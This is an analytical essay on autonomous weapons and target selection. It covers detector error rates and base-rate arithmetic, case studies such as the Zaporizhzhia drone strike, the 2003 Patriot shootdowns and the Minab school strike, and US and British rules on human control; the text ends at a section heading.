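If the drone at the edge of the wood dives on a combine harvester instead of the self-propelled gun, its detector has made a false match, and if it flies past the gun, the detector has missed. Engineers can often reduce one error only by accepting more of the other, for instance by changing the score an object needs before the software counts it as a target. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) reports a similar trade-off between models that look for small drones in thermal video. One model missed 42 per cent of the drones, and 37 per cent of its detections were false. A larger model missed 54 per cent, but only 3 per cent of its detections were false. A ship's crew under missile attack might reasonably accept many false matches to avoid a miss, while a unit searching a town should accept many misses to avoid a false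 match.

Recognising an object's type does not establish whose it is. Both armies in Ukraine use Soviet-designed 2S1 and 2S3 howitzers, so a drone's detector can identify the gun correctly and still direct the drone to attack its own side.

A weapon that recognises objects well can still attack the right object in the wrong circumstances. The law of war protects a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, but a detector trained to recognise soldiers will recognise this one too. It will also recognise a gun while a family is walking past, although the likely harm to the family may make the attack unlawful. Engineers can write rules for some of these situations, such as breaking off the attack when an unarmed person appears near the target. Each rule needs its own training pictures, and footage of people surrendering is probably much scarcer than footage of trucks.

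Some circumstances that matter to target selection do not appear in the camera image. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, gives the example of a child crouching by a road in a war zone, who might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues that soldiers work out which it is from behaviour and context, while software only compares the image with patterns it has learned. More cameras would help in some cases, but not when the deciding fact is something that happened an hour earlier or that everyone in the village knows.

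### Recognition outside the training conditions

Developers normally test a detector on pictures they held back from its training data. These pictures come from the same cameras and similar places as the training pictures, so the detector can perform much better on them than it will elsewhere.

Lenhard and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center trained a drone detector on one collection of thermal video. When they tested it on video held back from that collection, 3 per cent of its detections were false and it missed 54 per cent of the drones. On a second collection, which another team had filmed from the air with a camera that shows heat in artificial colours, 98 per cent of its detections were false and it missed almost every drone. It did much better on a third collection, where 3 per cent of its detections were false and it missed 64 per cent of the drones.

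Even within the original collection, the detector missed 12 per cent of drones over water and 22 per cent against the sky, but 64 per cent in front of buildings and 68 per cent in urban areas. It also mistook aircraft for drones and sometimes reacted to letters and numbers the camera had printed on the picture. An air-defence gun that relied on this detector would be least dependable in cities, where people most need protection and a stray shot does the most harm.

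Detectors for ground vehicles have comparable problems. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of freely available detectors on 80 new military videos from France and Norway. The task was easier than target selection because the detectors only had to find people and vehicles, not distinguish a tank from a car. Their average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a detector finds more objects with fewer false detections, was at most 29.3. On a stricter version of the score, no detector reached 10 for small objects seen from the air, which is how most targets first appear in a drone's camera.

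Extra training on civilian drone footage raised one model's score on aerial views from 17.5 to 27.1 but lowered its score on ground views from 26.9 to 18.9. These results understate what a purpose-built military system can do, because none of the detectors had trained on the new military videos and some lost points for trivial reasons, such as drawing a box around a tank that left out the barrel. The results are more relevant to a small company or armed group that downloads a detector and fits it to a drone without collecting its own images.

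Recognising targets is also difficult with infrared and radar. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) reports that one infrared detector found 89 and 93 per cent of targets in two standard image collections but only 30 per cent of the small ships in a set of satellite images. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) found that the same vehicle, viewed from the same angle, has a clearly different radar signature in a different scene.

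Training on images from the place where a weapon will be used makes its target detection much more accurate. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026), adding real infrared images from the new setting to the training data raised vehicle-detection scores by 16.7 points in one case and 26.7 in another. Some models also handle unfamiliar conditions better than others. *SULAND v2* (2026), a test of landmine detectors for drones and ground robots, found that every detector lost accuracy outside its training conditions, but the steadiest fell only from 88 to 80 on a 100-point scale. An army that has fought over the same ground for years and retrains its software every week can therefore keep errors down, but its weapons would be much less reliable in the first days of a war somewhere else.

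### The same module in two places

The share of a detector's flags that are right depends on what else is in the area, as in the search for one gun among 200 other objects. The table covers two areas with 10,000 objects each and assumes a detector that finds 90 per cent of targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other objects. These rates are illustrative, and much better than most of the measurements above.

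| | 1 object in 100 is a target | Half the objects are targets |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 100 | 5,000 |
| Other objects | 9,900 | 5,000 |
| Targets flagged | 90 | 4,500 |
| Other objects flagged | 99 | 50 |
| All flagged objects | 189 | 4,550 |
| Share of flagged objects that are targets | 48% | 99% |

Among the objects that a detector flags, the share that are targets is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of all objects that are targets, *d* is the share of targets that the detector finds, and *f* is the share of other objects that it wrongly flags. When targets are rare, 1 − *p* is close to 1, so even a small *f* produces many false matches.

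A module with these error rates could be acceptable against a column of armoured vehicles on an empty road. In a town where one vehicle in a hundred is military, more than half of its attacks would hit something else. Even if a manufacturer truthfully says that the detector wrongly flags only 1 per cent of other objects, a buyer can't tell whether the weapon is safe to use without considering where it will be sent.

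In practice, the error rates would also get worse in the town. If the detector found only 60 per cent of targets and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of other objects, it would flag 60 targets and 495 other objects, so only about one attack in nine would be right. The share of correct attacks also falls once drones have destroyed most of the guns in an area, because fewer of the objects that the next drones flag will be guns, unless someone narrows or stops the search.

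### Decoys and disguises

A detector's error rate is measured on objects that nobody designed to fool it, but an enemy can look for whatever the software gets wrong and produce more of it. If a battery sets out ten dummy guns beside its ten real ones and the detector can't tell them apart, about half of the drones will attack dummies, even if the detector rarely mistakes a tractor for a gun. Wasting a drone on a dummy is a military loss rather than a crime, but a dummy placed beside an occupied house puts the people inside at risk.

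Decoys fool people too. Serbian forces set out dummy tanks in Kosovo in 1999, and NATO pilots bombed some of them. A pilot who learns of the trick can become suspicious during the same mission, but most drones keep using the model that engineers loaded before launch.

Camouflage mainly causes misses, but it can also make a detector confuse one vehicle with another. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on pictures of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. The detectors performed substantially worse on vehicles under branches, netting and multispectral covers, which also hide heat. Most of the vehicles were close to the camera and plainly visible, so the difficulty was telling the types apart. In a war between armies with different equipment, a detector with this problem can confuse enemy and friendly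 tanks. The researchers then used image generators to add artificial camouflage to the training pictures. This recovered about 20 points on the 100-point detection score for branches and 14 for netting, but only about 4 for multispectral covers, even after they adapted the generator to real examples.

Attackers can also make a weapon look civilian. Houthi forces in Yemen have used fishing boats to camouflage explosive craft, and some attack boats have carried dummy crews. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) says such disguises can mislead human lookouts as well as cameras. If a navy responded by adding fishing boats to its target profile, it would put real fishermen at risk, because a detector that worked correctly would flag their boats too.

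Civilians have begun using deception to protect themselves. Tom's Hardware reports that defenders in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to disrupt image recognition.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in the south-eastern Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. РБК-Україна's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* (2026) reported two dead and nine injured that day. The death toll later rose to three. The Insider names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

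The fullest account is Kramer (2026), *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a *New York Times* investigation whose sources were Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it was close, its software chose the exact target, most likely the station's propane tanks, which it had learned to recognise. The operators therefore chose the class of object as well as the place.

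Ukrainian investigators drew this conclusion partly because the drones had no antennas through which an operator could have steered them. The unencrypted Nvidia minicomputers held the code listing the drones' target classes, along with pictures of the terrain that a drone could compare with its camera view to stay on course.

The missing antennas prove little by themselves because, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a drone without a radio link could be following a programmed route. The code for recognising propane tanks is stronger evidence, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need it. But the code does not show what a drone selected on a particular flight. The two drones that Ukrainian officials showed to the *Times* had failed to explode in other attacks, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone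 does not appear in the *Times* article. The account of that drone's last seconds therefore rests on the findings of one side in the war, though those findings are consistent with the hardware that reporters photographed and Nvidia identified.

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the *Times* that this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with a self-targeting system. It is not strong evidence that such systems misidentify targets. If the investigators are right, the detector may have found what its makers had trained it to find, and the civilians died because the drone failed to fly around a building. A drone flying a fixed route to the same tanks might also have hit the building.

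People had also already decided to attack a civilian site. *Russia's new target* (Paton Walsh, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider campaign in which Ukrainian officials say Russia hit more than 200 fuel stations in June and July. Zaporizhzhia's acting mayor counted 54 strikes on the city's petrol stations in 24 days and said the targets had no military significance. Soldiers do stop at Ukrainian petrol stations, but so do evacuees and lorry drivers, and software that recognises a propane tank cannot tell who is using the station.

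Autonomy did remove one chance to avoid the deaths, because without a radio link nobody could see the wall or the people beneath it and turn the drone away. A Russian pilot might not have turned it away either, given the campaign against petrol stations.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a missile, and the battery's crew acted on that classification. People ordered both launches, so neither was an attack by a fully autonomous weapon.

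The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March when the Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation (radar-homing) missile flying straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found many contributing causes. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. The Patriot battery lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The Patriot's target profile was too broad because its programmers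 had based it on anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have, and a Tornado coming in to land matched that profile. If the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

US investigators gave a narrower explanation. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the IFF failure. Central Command found that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, and that no one had been negligent. The two inquiries are compatible, since the British board also accepted that the crew had obeyed their rules, but it listed those rules among the causes.

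On 2 April, near Karbala in central Iraq, a Patriot battery mistook Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and alerted a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, another battery also identified the aircraft as a missile and concluded that it was under attack. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), each report made the operators more confident in the other reports, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

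Agreement between observers is strong evidence only if they make their mistakes independently. Two independent observers who are each wrong once in 100 cases will both be wrong once in 10,000. If they use the same type of radar and the same target profile, they are likely to make the same mistakes, so the second report adds little evidence. Shared software is a plausible reason the operators mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile, but the published summary of the investigation doesn't explain the mistake. Agreement would also be weaker evidence in a swarm of drones that use identical detectors to confirm one another's targets.

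The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported figures for the Patriot that illustrate the arithmetic in the table. In 30 days the batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, destroying eight and probably the ninth. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties over the same period, more than 4,000 for each missile. The batteries mistakenly shot down two coalition aircraft, an error rate of about 1 in 20,000 sorties, but these were 2 of the 11 engagements counted here. If there had been 900 incoming missiles and the same error rate, about 1 engagement in 450 would have been against a friendly aircraft.

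The board observed that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited the heavy missile attacks its designers had expected, but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. Army training had taught operators to trust the software too much, a problem that affects many automated systems. The board also found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very badly, as it had in many exercises before the war. It recommended repairing that system, sharing more information between air defences, and giving Patriot operators more control.

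### Would people do better?

People make the same kinds of mistakes when they select targets themselves. On a training range in Kuwait in March 2001, a US Navy pilot mistook an observation post for the target and dropped three 500-pound bombs on it, killing six people, according to *Pilot Error Caused Bombing Deaths at Kuwaiti Range* (Rhem, 2001). In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. Navy investigators attributed this to too little joint training, poor cohesion in the carrier group, and a crew that did not challenge the mistake forcefully enough, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

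Ramos begins his argument for human judgement with an error of his own. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, his snipers and machine-gunners reported enemy movement, and intercepted radio messages seemed to confirm it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He concedes that software that compared the reports and pointed out contradictions might have helped, but in close combat he would still leave the decision to a person.

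The people in his example had experience, context and several sources and were still wrong, so it supports advice from machines more than confidence in people. Ramos also accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered settings such as open ocean and structured airspace. The loss of the Tornado is a reason for caution even there, because the aircraft was following published procedures for returning to base.

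Machines could make fewer mistakes than people for several reasons. A Patriot crew who believe a missile is coming at them have good reason to fire early, but a drone has no crew to protect, so its owner can program it to hold fire whenever the target match is doubtful. Software also doesn't tire. In a simulated surveillance-camera watch that Reifschneider cites, two-thirds of the operators missed an important event within the area they were watching, and experienced staff did no better than novices. After an error, engineers can run the same scene through the software thousands of times and correct every copy, whereas an army has to retrain its soldiers one by one.

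Kramer reports that some experts argue armies should be required to put AI in their weapons. Unlike an ordinary shell or bomb, a weapon with a camera could check what is at its aim point and turn away. This argument is good if the weapon would replace a shell, but much weaker if it would replace an FPV drone whose pilot is already watching the target on video.

A tired pilot's mistakes affect only the drones that pilot flies, but if 50,000 drones carry the same detector, they all share its blind spots. An enemy who finds one can exploit it along the whole front until an update arrives. The same flaw could also cause several wrongful attacks on the same day, which would be particularly dangerous if they hit a country outside the war.

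A lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer errors. Suppose, using invented figures, that pilots make 100 attacks and hit the wrong object in 5 per cent of them, while autonomous drones do so in 2 per cent but are cheap enough for 1,000 attacks. The pilots make 5 mistakes and the drones make 20. Whether autonomy saves lives therefore depends partly on how many attacks it adds, which is hard to predict from a test of the detector.

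## What is left for commanders to control?

When a weapon selects its own targets, the commander sets limits in advance on which types of object it may attack, in what area and for how long. The commander therefore has to decide earlier than when people choose each target, because that choice can wait until just before the strike. These limits can be so tight that they almost amount to choosing the target, or so loose that nobody can predict what the weapon will hit. After launch, the commander's control depends mostly on whether the radio link still works.

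### One mission, from planning to recall

In an invented example, a brigade commander sends six drones to destroy self-propelled guns along the edge of a wood 15 km behind the front. The drones may attack only self-propelled guns, only in a strip 4 km long and 500 metres wide, and only between 10:00 and 10:30.

| Step | What the commander can know | What the commander can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, from 08:30 | Reconnaissance pictures from 08:30 show two guns and no civilians. Tests give the detector's error rate on similar ground. | Everything. The commander can also narrow the area, shorten the attack window or wait for newer pictures. |
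| Launch, 09:40 | The crew watch live video from each drone. | Any drone, by radio |
| Loss of radio contact, 09:55 | Jamming cuts the link. The crew know where each drone was and can estimate where it is now. | Nothing, unless engineers programmed the drones to turn back when the link fails |
| Change on the ground, 10:10 | Families leaving a nearby village stop their tractors beside one of the guns. A reconnaissance drone outside the jamming films them. | Nothing. The commander can see the families but can't contact the drones. |
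| Recall, 10:12 | The crew transmit the order and receive no acknowledgement. | Nothing. The drones' own clocks end the attack at 10:30. |

For 18 minutes, the commander knows that an attack on that gun could kill the families and has no way to prevent it. The commander made the important decision during planning, by choosing what the drones would do if they lost contact. If they turn back, the enemy can defeat every attack with a jammer, but if they carry on, nobody can recall them. The commander could also have let them carry on for only ten minutes, or only in the part of the strip furthest from the road.

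Operating limits are only as reliable as the equipment that enforces them. A time limit needs only a clock. An area limit needs navigation, but jamming often blocks satellite signals as well as the radio link. A drone that estimates its position from speed and heading, with an error of 3 per cent of the distance flown, could be 450 metres off after 15 km, which is almost the width of the strip. Comparing the camera view with stored pictures of the terrain can correct this error. A limit on target types is subject to the detector's errors.

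The commander can also reduce the risk by using newer information. If civilian vehicles reach the strip at random, once every two hours on average, the chance that at least one arrives within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/2). Between the pictures at 08:30 and the end of the attack at 10:30, that chance is 63 per cent. If the crew check the strip again at 09:55, just before they lose contact, and the attack window closes at 10:10, the chance falls to 12 per cent.

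The main American rules, set out in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), require a weapon to complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operators intend. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. A drone that has lost contact can't get that input, so it would have to break off if it strayed outside the strip. But losing contact does not by itself require it to stop, and the drones in this example could stay within every limit and still kill the families.

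### The military case for delegation

Armed forces have good reasons to accept this loss of control, and the most immediate is jamming. A drone that still needs permission to attack is useless once the enemy has cut its link. Terminal guidance already solves this problem when a pilot can mark the target before losing contact, typically within the last kilometre. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which jammers can't affect but which limits the drones' range and can snag. Jamming therefore justifies autonomous target selection mainly when the link fails before anyone has seen the target, as it does in the example.

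Speed is a stronger argument for autonomous target selection in defensive weapons than in weapons that search along a wood. An anti-ship missile flying just above the waves at nearly the speed of sound reaches a ship about a minute and a half after it comes over the horizon, and a missile three times as fast takes about 30 seconds. If several missiles arrive at once, the crew can have no time to approve each shot. An attacker rarely has to decide that fast whether to strike a parked gun, though there is less time when gun crews fire and drive away within minutes.

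The number of pilots also limits how many attacks a brigade can make with piloted drones. If 30 pilots each need half an hour for one flight, they can make at most 60 attacks an hour, however many drones the brigade owns. With autonomous drones, the brigade can make as many attacks as its crews can launch, though more attacks can mean more mistakes.

### Ekelhof's argument that many people select a target

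Focusing on the last minutes of an attack can exaggerate how much any one person used to decide. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) argued that people exercise control throughout the targeting process, not mainly at the weapon. Ekelhof attended targeting courses and war games and spoke with more than fifty military practitioners.

NATO doctrine divides the long filtering process that Sari describes into six phases. People turn political guidance into military tasks, check and rank targets, and match a weapon to each one. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. On this view, a pilot who releases a bomb carries out a choice that dozens of people have already made. Ekelhof concludes that the debate should be about autonomous *targeting*, since software used earlier in the process could weaken human control, or strengthen it by giving people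 a better picture of the situation.

This argument is harder to apply to a weapon that nobody can recall. In the example, every phase in which people select targets is over by 09:55. Those people can establish that self-propelled guns are lawful targets and that the strip was empty at 08:30, but they cannot know that tractors will stop there at 10:10. An artillery shell can't be recalled either, but it usually lands within a minute or two, at a place that somebody chose. The drones have 35 minutes after losing contact, and they select targets from whatever is in the strip.

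Ekelhof also found that the guidance passed down the chain of command is often vague. Experienced staff can interpret a vague instruction as circumstances change, whereas a detector needs an exact target profile before launch. Autonomy therefore makes the early phases more important, as Ekelhof's argument implies, but it also removes people who could have corrected mistakes made in those phases.

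### Supervision at machine speed

Keeping the radio link open preserves control only if the supervisor has time to use it. Suppose one person supervises 20 drones. Each drone flags a target every five minutes on average and attacks ten seconds later unless the supervisor stops it. The supervisor sees four flags a minute and needs 20 seconds to check each one, so every attack begins before the check is finished. Lengthening the delay to a minute would help, but the supervisor could still check only three of every four flags. With ten drones and a one-minute delay, the supervisor could check most flags but could miss some when several arrive close together.

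The Department of Defense defines a supervised weapon as one designed so that operators can intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". By that standard, the first arrangement would not count as supervision, even though the supervisor has a screen and a stop button. To fix it, the commander would have to use fewer drones, lengthen the delay or restrict the search to places where fewer objects resemble targets, because telling the supervisor to concentrate harder would not be enough.

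A ship's crew facing a missile raid cannot allow more time before the weapon fires. Their useful decision comes earlier, when they judge whether friendly aircraft are nearby and whether to switch on the automatic mode. They supervise the conditions under which the weapon fires more than the individual shots.

### Over-reliance on machine advice

When a person must approve each attack, the weapon waits for a decision, so time is less of a problem. But the person may trust the software too much and simply accept what it proposes, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. If five of every 100 targets the software proposes are wrong and the operator catches only one, the weapon attacks the other four with human approval.

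In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this tendency on 9,000 adults in nine countries with AI industries of different sizes. Participants tried to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. The researchers also varied their description of the adviser's competence.

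Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias was greatest among people with a little knowledge of AI and levelled off among those with the most. Task difficulty, participants' general trust in AI and the adviser's stated competence also affected the results.

The participants were members of the public and nobody's life depended on their answers, so an army can't use the experiment to estimate how often its own operators will approve a wrong target. The experiment also didn't follow people as they learned, so it doesn't prove that training reduces the bias. But it is a reason to worry about training as short as that of Ukrainian drone crews, which may make them confident in the software without teaching them when it fails.

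### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials.

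No published evidence suggests that the missiles selected the school themselves. The American military had listed it as a target, as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The strike is therefore evidence about targeting aids and the people who rely on them, not about autonomous weapons.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Satellite pictures show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and by 2018 it had a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. Planners later entered the site, still classified as military, into Maven, Palantir's targeting software, and it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day.

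Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told reporters that some staff at US Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven. Those staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

The attack plan also left little time to check targets. The administration wanted an overwhelming first blow, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. According to the Los Angeles Times, Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no member of that team reviewed the site. The review was not required, and nobody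 knows whether it would have caught the error.

Many people were involved at several stages between the database and the launch, much as Ekelhof describes. But such checks add little protection if everyone, including the person who approves the target, relies on the same wrong record.

It is less certain that AI caused the error. The wrong classification dated from years before the war, so a slower process using the same database might have made the same mistake. Former military officials quoted by Military Times blamed people for feeding Maven stale data. The outlet also reports that Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60 per cent of the time, but poor image recognition is not known to have played a part in this strike. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that available reporting does not establish that an AI system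 independently decided to attack the school.

The fullest account comes from unnamed officials. The Pentagon had still not published its findings in late November, according to *Newsweek*. Members of Congress asked whether a person had verified the target but received no public answer. United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

Better software might also have prevented the strike. The school had a website and was active on social media, so an automated comparison with public sources could have raised a warning. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function has already caught some anomalies.

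### Directive 3000.09 and its approval steps

Under Directive 3000.09, the United States requires designers of autonomous weapons to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the quoted phrase has never had a clear definition. A commander who sets narrow limits and then loses contact with the weapon could meet the judgment requirement.

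Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before troops receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times, along with the under secretary for research and engineering the first time and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment the second. The reviewers check that the weapon can keep to its operating limits and that its design and planned use account for risks to anything that is not a target. In the second review, they also check that it has been tested under realistic conditions, that operators have clear procedures for switching it off, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves unexpectedly.

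The rule expressly covers an autonomous weapon made by modifying a non-autonomous one. An army would need both approvals to update a terminal-guidance drone so that it chose its own targets, even if the hardware stayed the same. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. The department sets no numerical threshold for a substantial change, so a unit that retrains its detectors every week would face a difficult judgement about whether each update qualifies.

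Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to select their own targets
- supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at equipment
- supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again only against equipment
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

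The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. An exempt weapon still needs testing and a legal review, and a commander may not use it outside its exemption without senior approval.

Outsiders can't tell how strictly the Pentagon applies these rules. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that when campaigners asked whether any weapon had gone through the review, a defence official would not comment on individual systems. More recent evidence on related guidelines is mixed. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a congressional watchdog's survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the guidelines, but four said their project's requirements did not align with them, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor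 the system continuously after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons, but continuous monitoring is essential for a detector that becomes less accurate as its surroundings change.

### Changes to the American rules in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). The deadline was 3 September. As of early December there was no known public report of a new version, though the Pentagon may have changed the text without announcing it.

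In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if a revision of its autonomous weapons policy shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian harm. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favoured a more limited update of the definitions.

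The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed writing the directive's review process into law. Its draft would also require that operators be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or terminate its attack, and that the weapon record how it selected targets. These requirements would be difficult to apply to the six drones in the example. The drones might comply if "termination" includes a clock that ends the attack at 10:30, but they would not if it means that a person must always be able to stop them. The committee approved the draft in June, and Liang described its path through the full Congress as uncertain.

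The Pentagon has shortened some other approvals. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a 28 September order under which lawyers should review counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need. Under the order, commanders must also weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a weapon. Two days later, Hegseth ordered officials to prepare for a separate Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

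The Pentagon had also approved a revised doctrine in April 2026 on how the armed forces choose targets. It did not publish the doctrine, but Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and NDTV carried its report. The doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions, and it envisages future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Humans would then supervise actions instead of approving them. The doctrine adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

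Those passages come from a chapter about the future, so they do not authorise any particular weapon. The doctrine includes a warning against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area. But it does not specify how much oversight is enough.

A Pentagon official asked about the changes told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Phalanx and Patriot can do both in their automatic modes, so the statement is accurate only if "AI technologies" excludes older automated weapons. Commanders need rules that cover what a weapon does, whatever software it uses.

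### Britain's debate and Ukraine's practice

In mid-2026, British officials were considering dropping the requirement that people always choose the target, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. One official argued that Britain's adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". The armed forces minister, Al Carns, has said Britain must be able to take the human out of the loop when necessary, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, which relays an article in *The Guardian*.

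In 2014 David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired a commission that doubted whether autonomous weapons could safely distinguish civilians from combatants. He has since changed his mind and believes that machines could apply ethical rules written by people, who would supervise the system without authorising every attack. His argument depends on software being able to judge whether a target is lawful and whether civilians would die, which is much harder than recognising a vehicle.

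The British government might be able to stop requiring a person to choose each target with little or no change to its stated policy. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reports that the defence ministry has "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon" and requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports that Luke Pollard, a minister, told Parliament that people must remain responsible and accountable for decisions to use force. The government could argue that a commander who sets the operating limits is sufficiently involved.

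Semafor reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control. For long-range strikes, however, people still make most of the important choices in advance, for example in the detailed flight plans for the Lyutyi drone. If software replaced the operator on the final approach to an oil refinery, it would choose among the tanks and other equipment at a site that people had already selected.

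Long flights suit fixed targets because information about such targets stays useful for longer. A drone cruising at 150 km/h needs almost seven hours to fly 1,000 km. A refinery will still be there when it arrives, though the number of workers near the tanks may have changed. A mobile gun could have moved many kilometres, so the drone would have to search a larger area, and its commander would know less about what else was in that area.

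Ukrainian crews near the front have a practical reason to keep a person involved. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half the targets because the rest are camouflaged. A pilot who can still see the video may find some of the targets the software misses.

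## Who is responsible for an attack on a target that no person chose?

A commander who sends an autonomous weapon where it will obviously kill civilians can be guilty of a war crime, as with any other weapon. If nobody intended a wrongful attack and everyone involved took reasonable care to prevent it, probably no one is criminally liable, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone deserves blame. They use the term "responsibility gap" for a wrongful harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. The state that used the weapon may still owe compensation, but victims seldom receive it. Adding target selection to an existing weapon can make responsibility harder to establish, because companies and soldiers share the work and each may know only part of what the weapon will do.

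### Sparrow's argument

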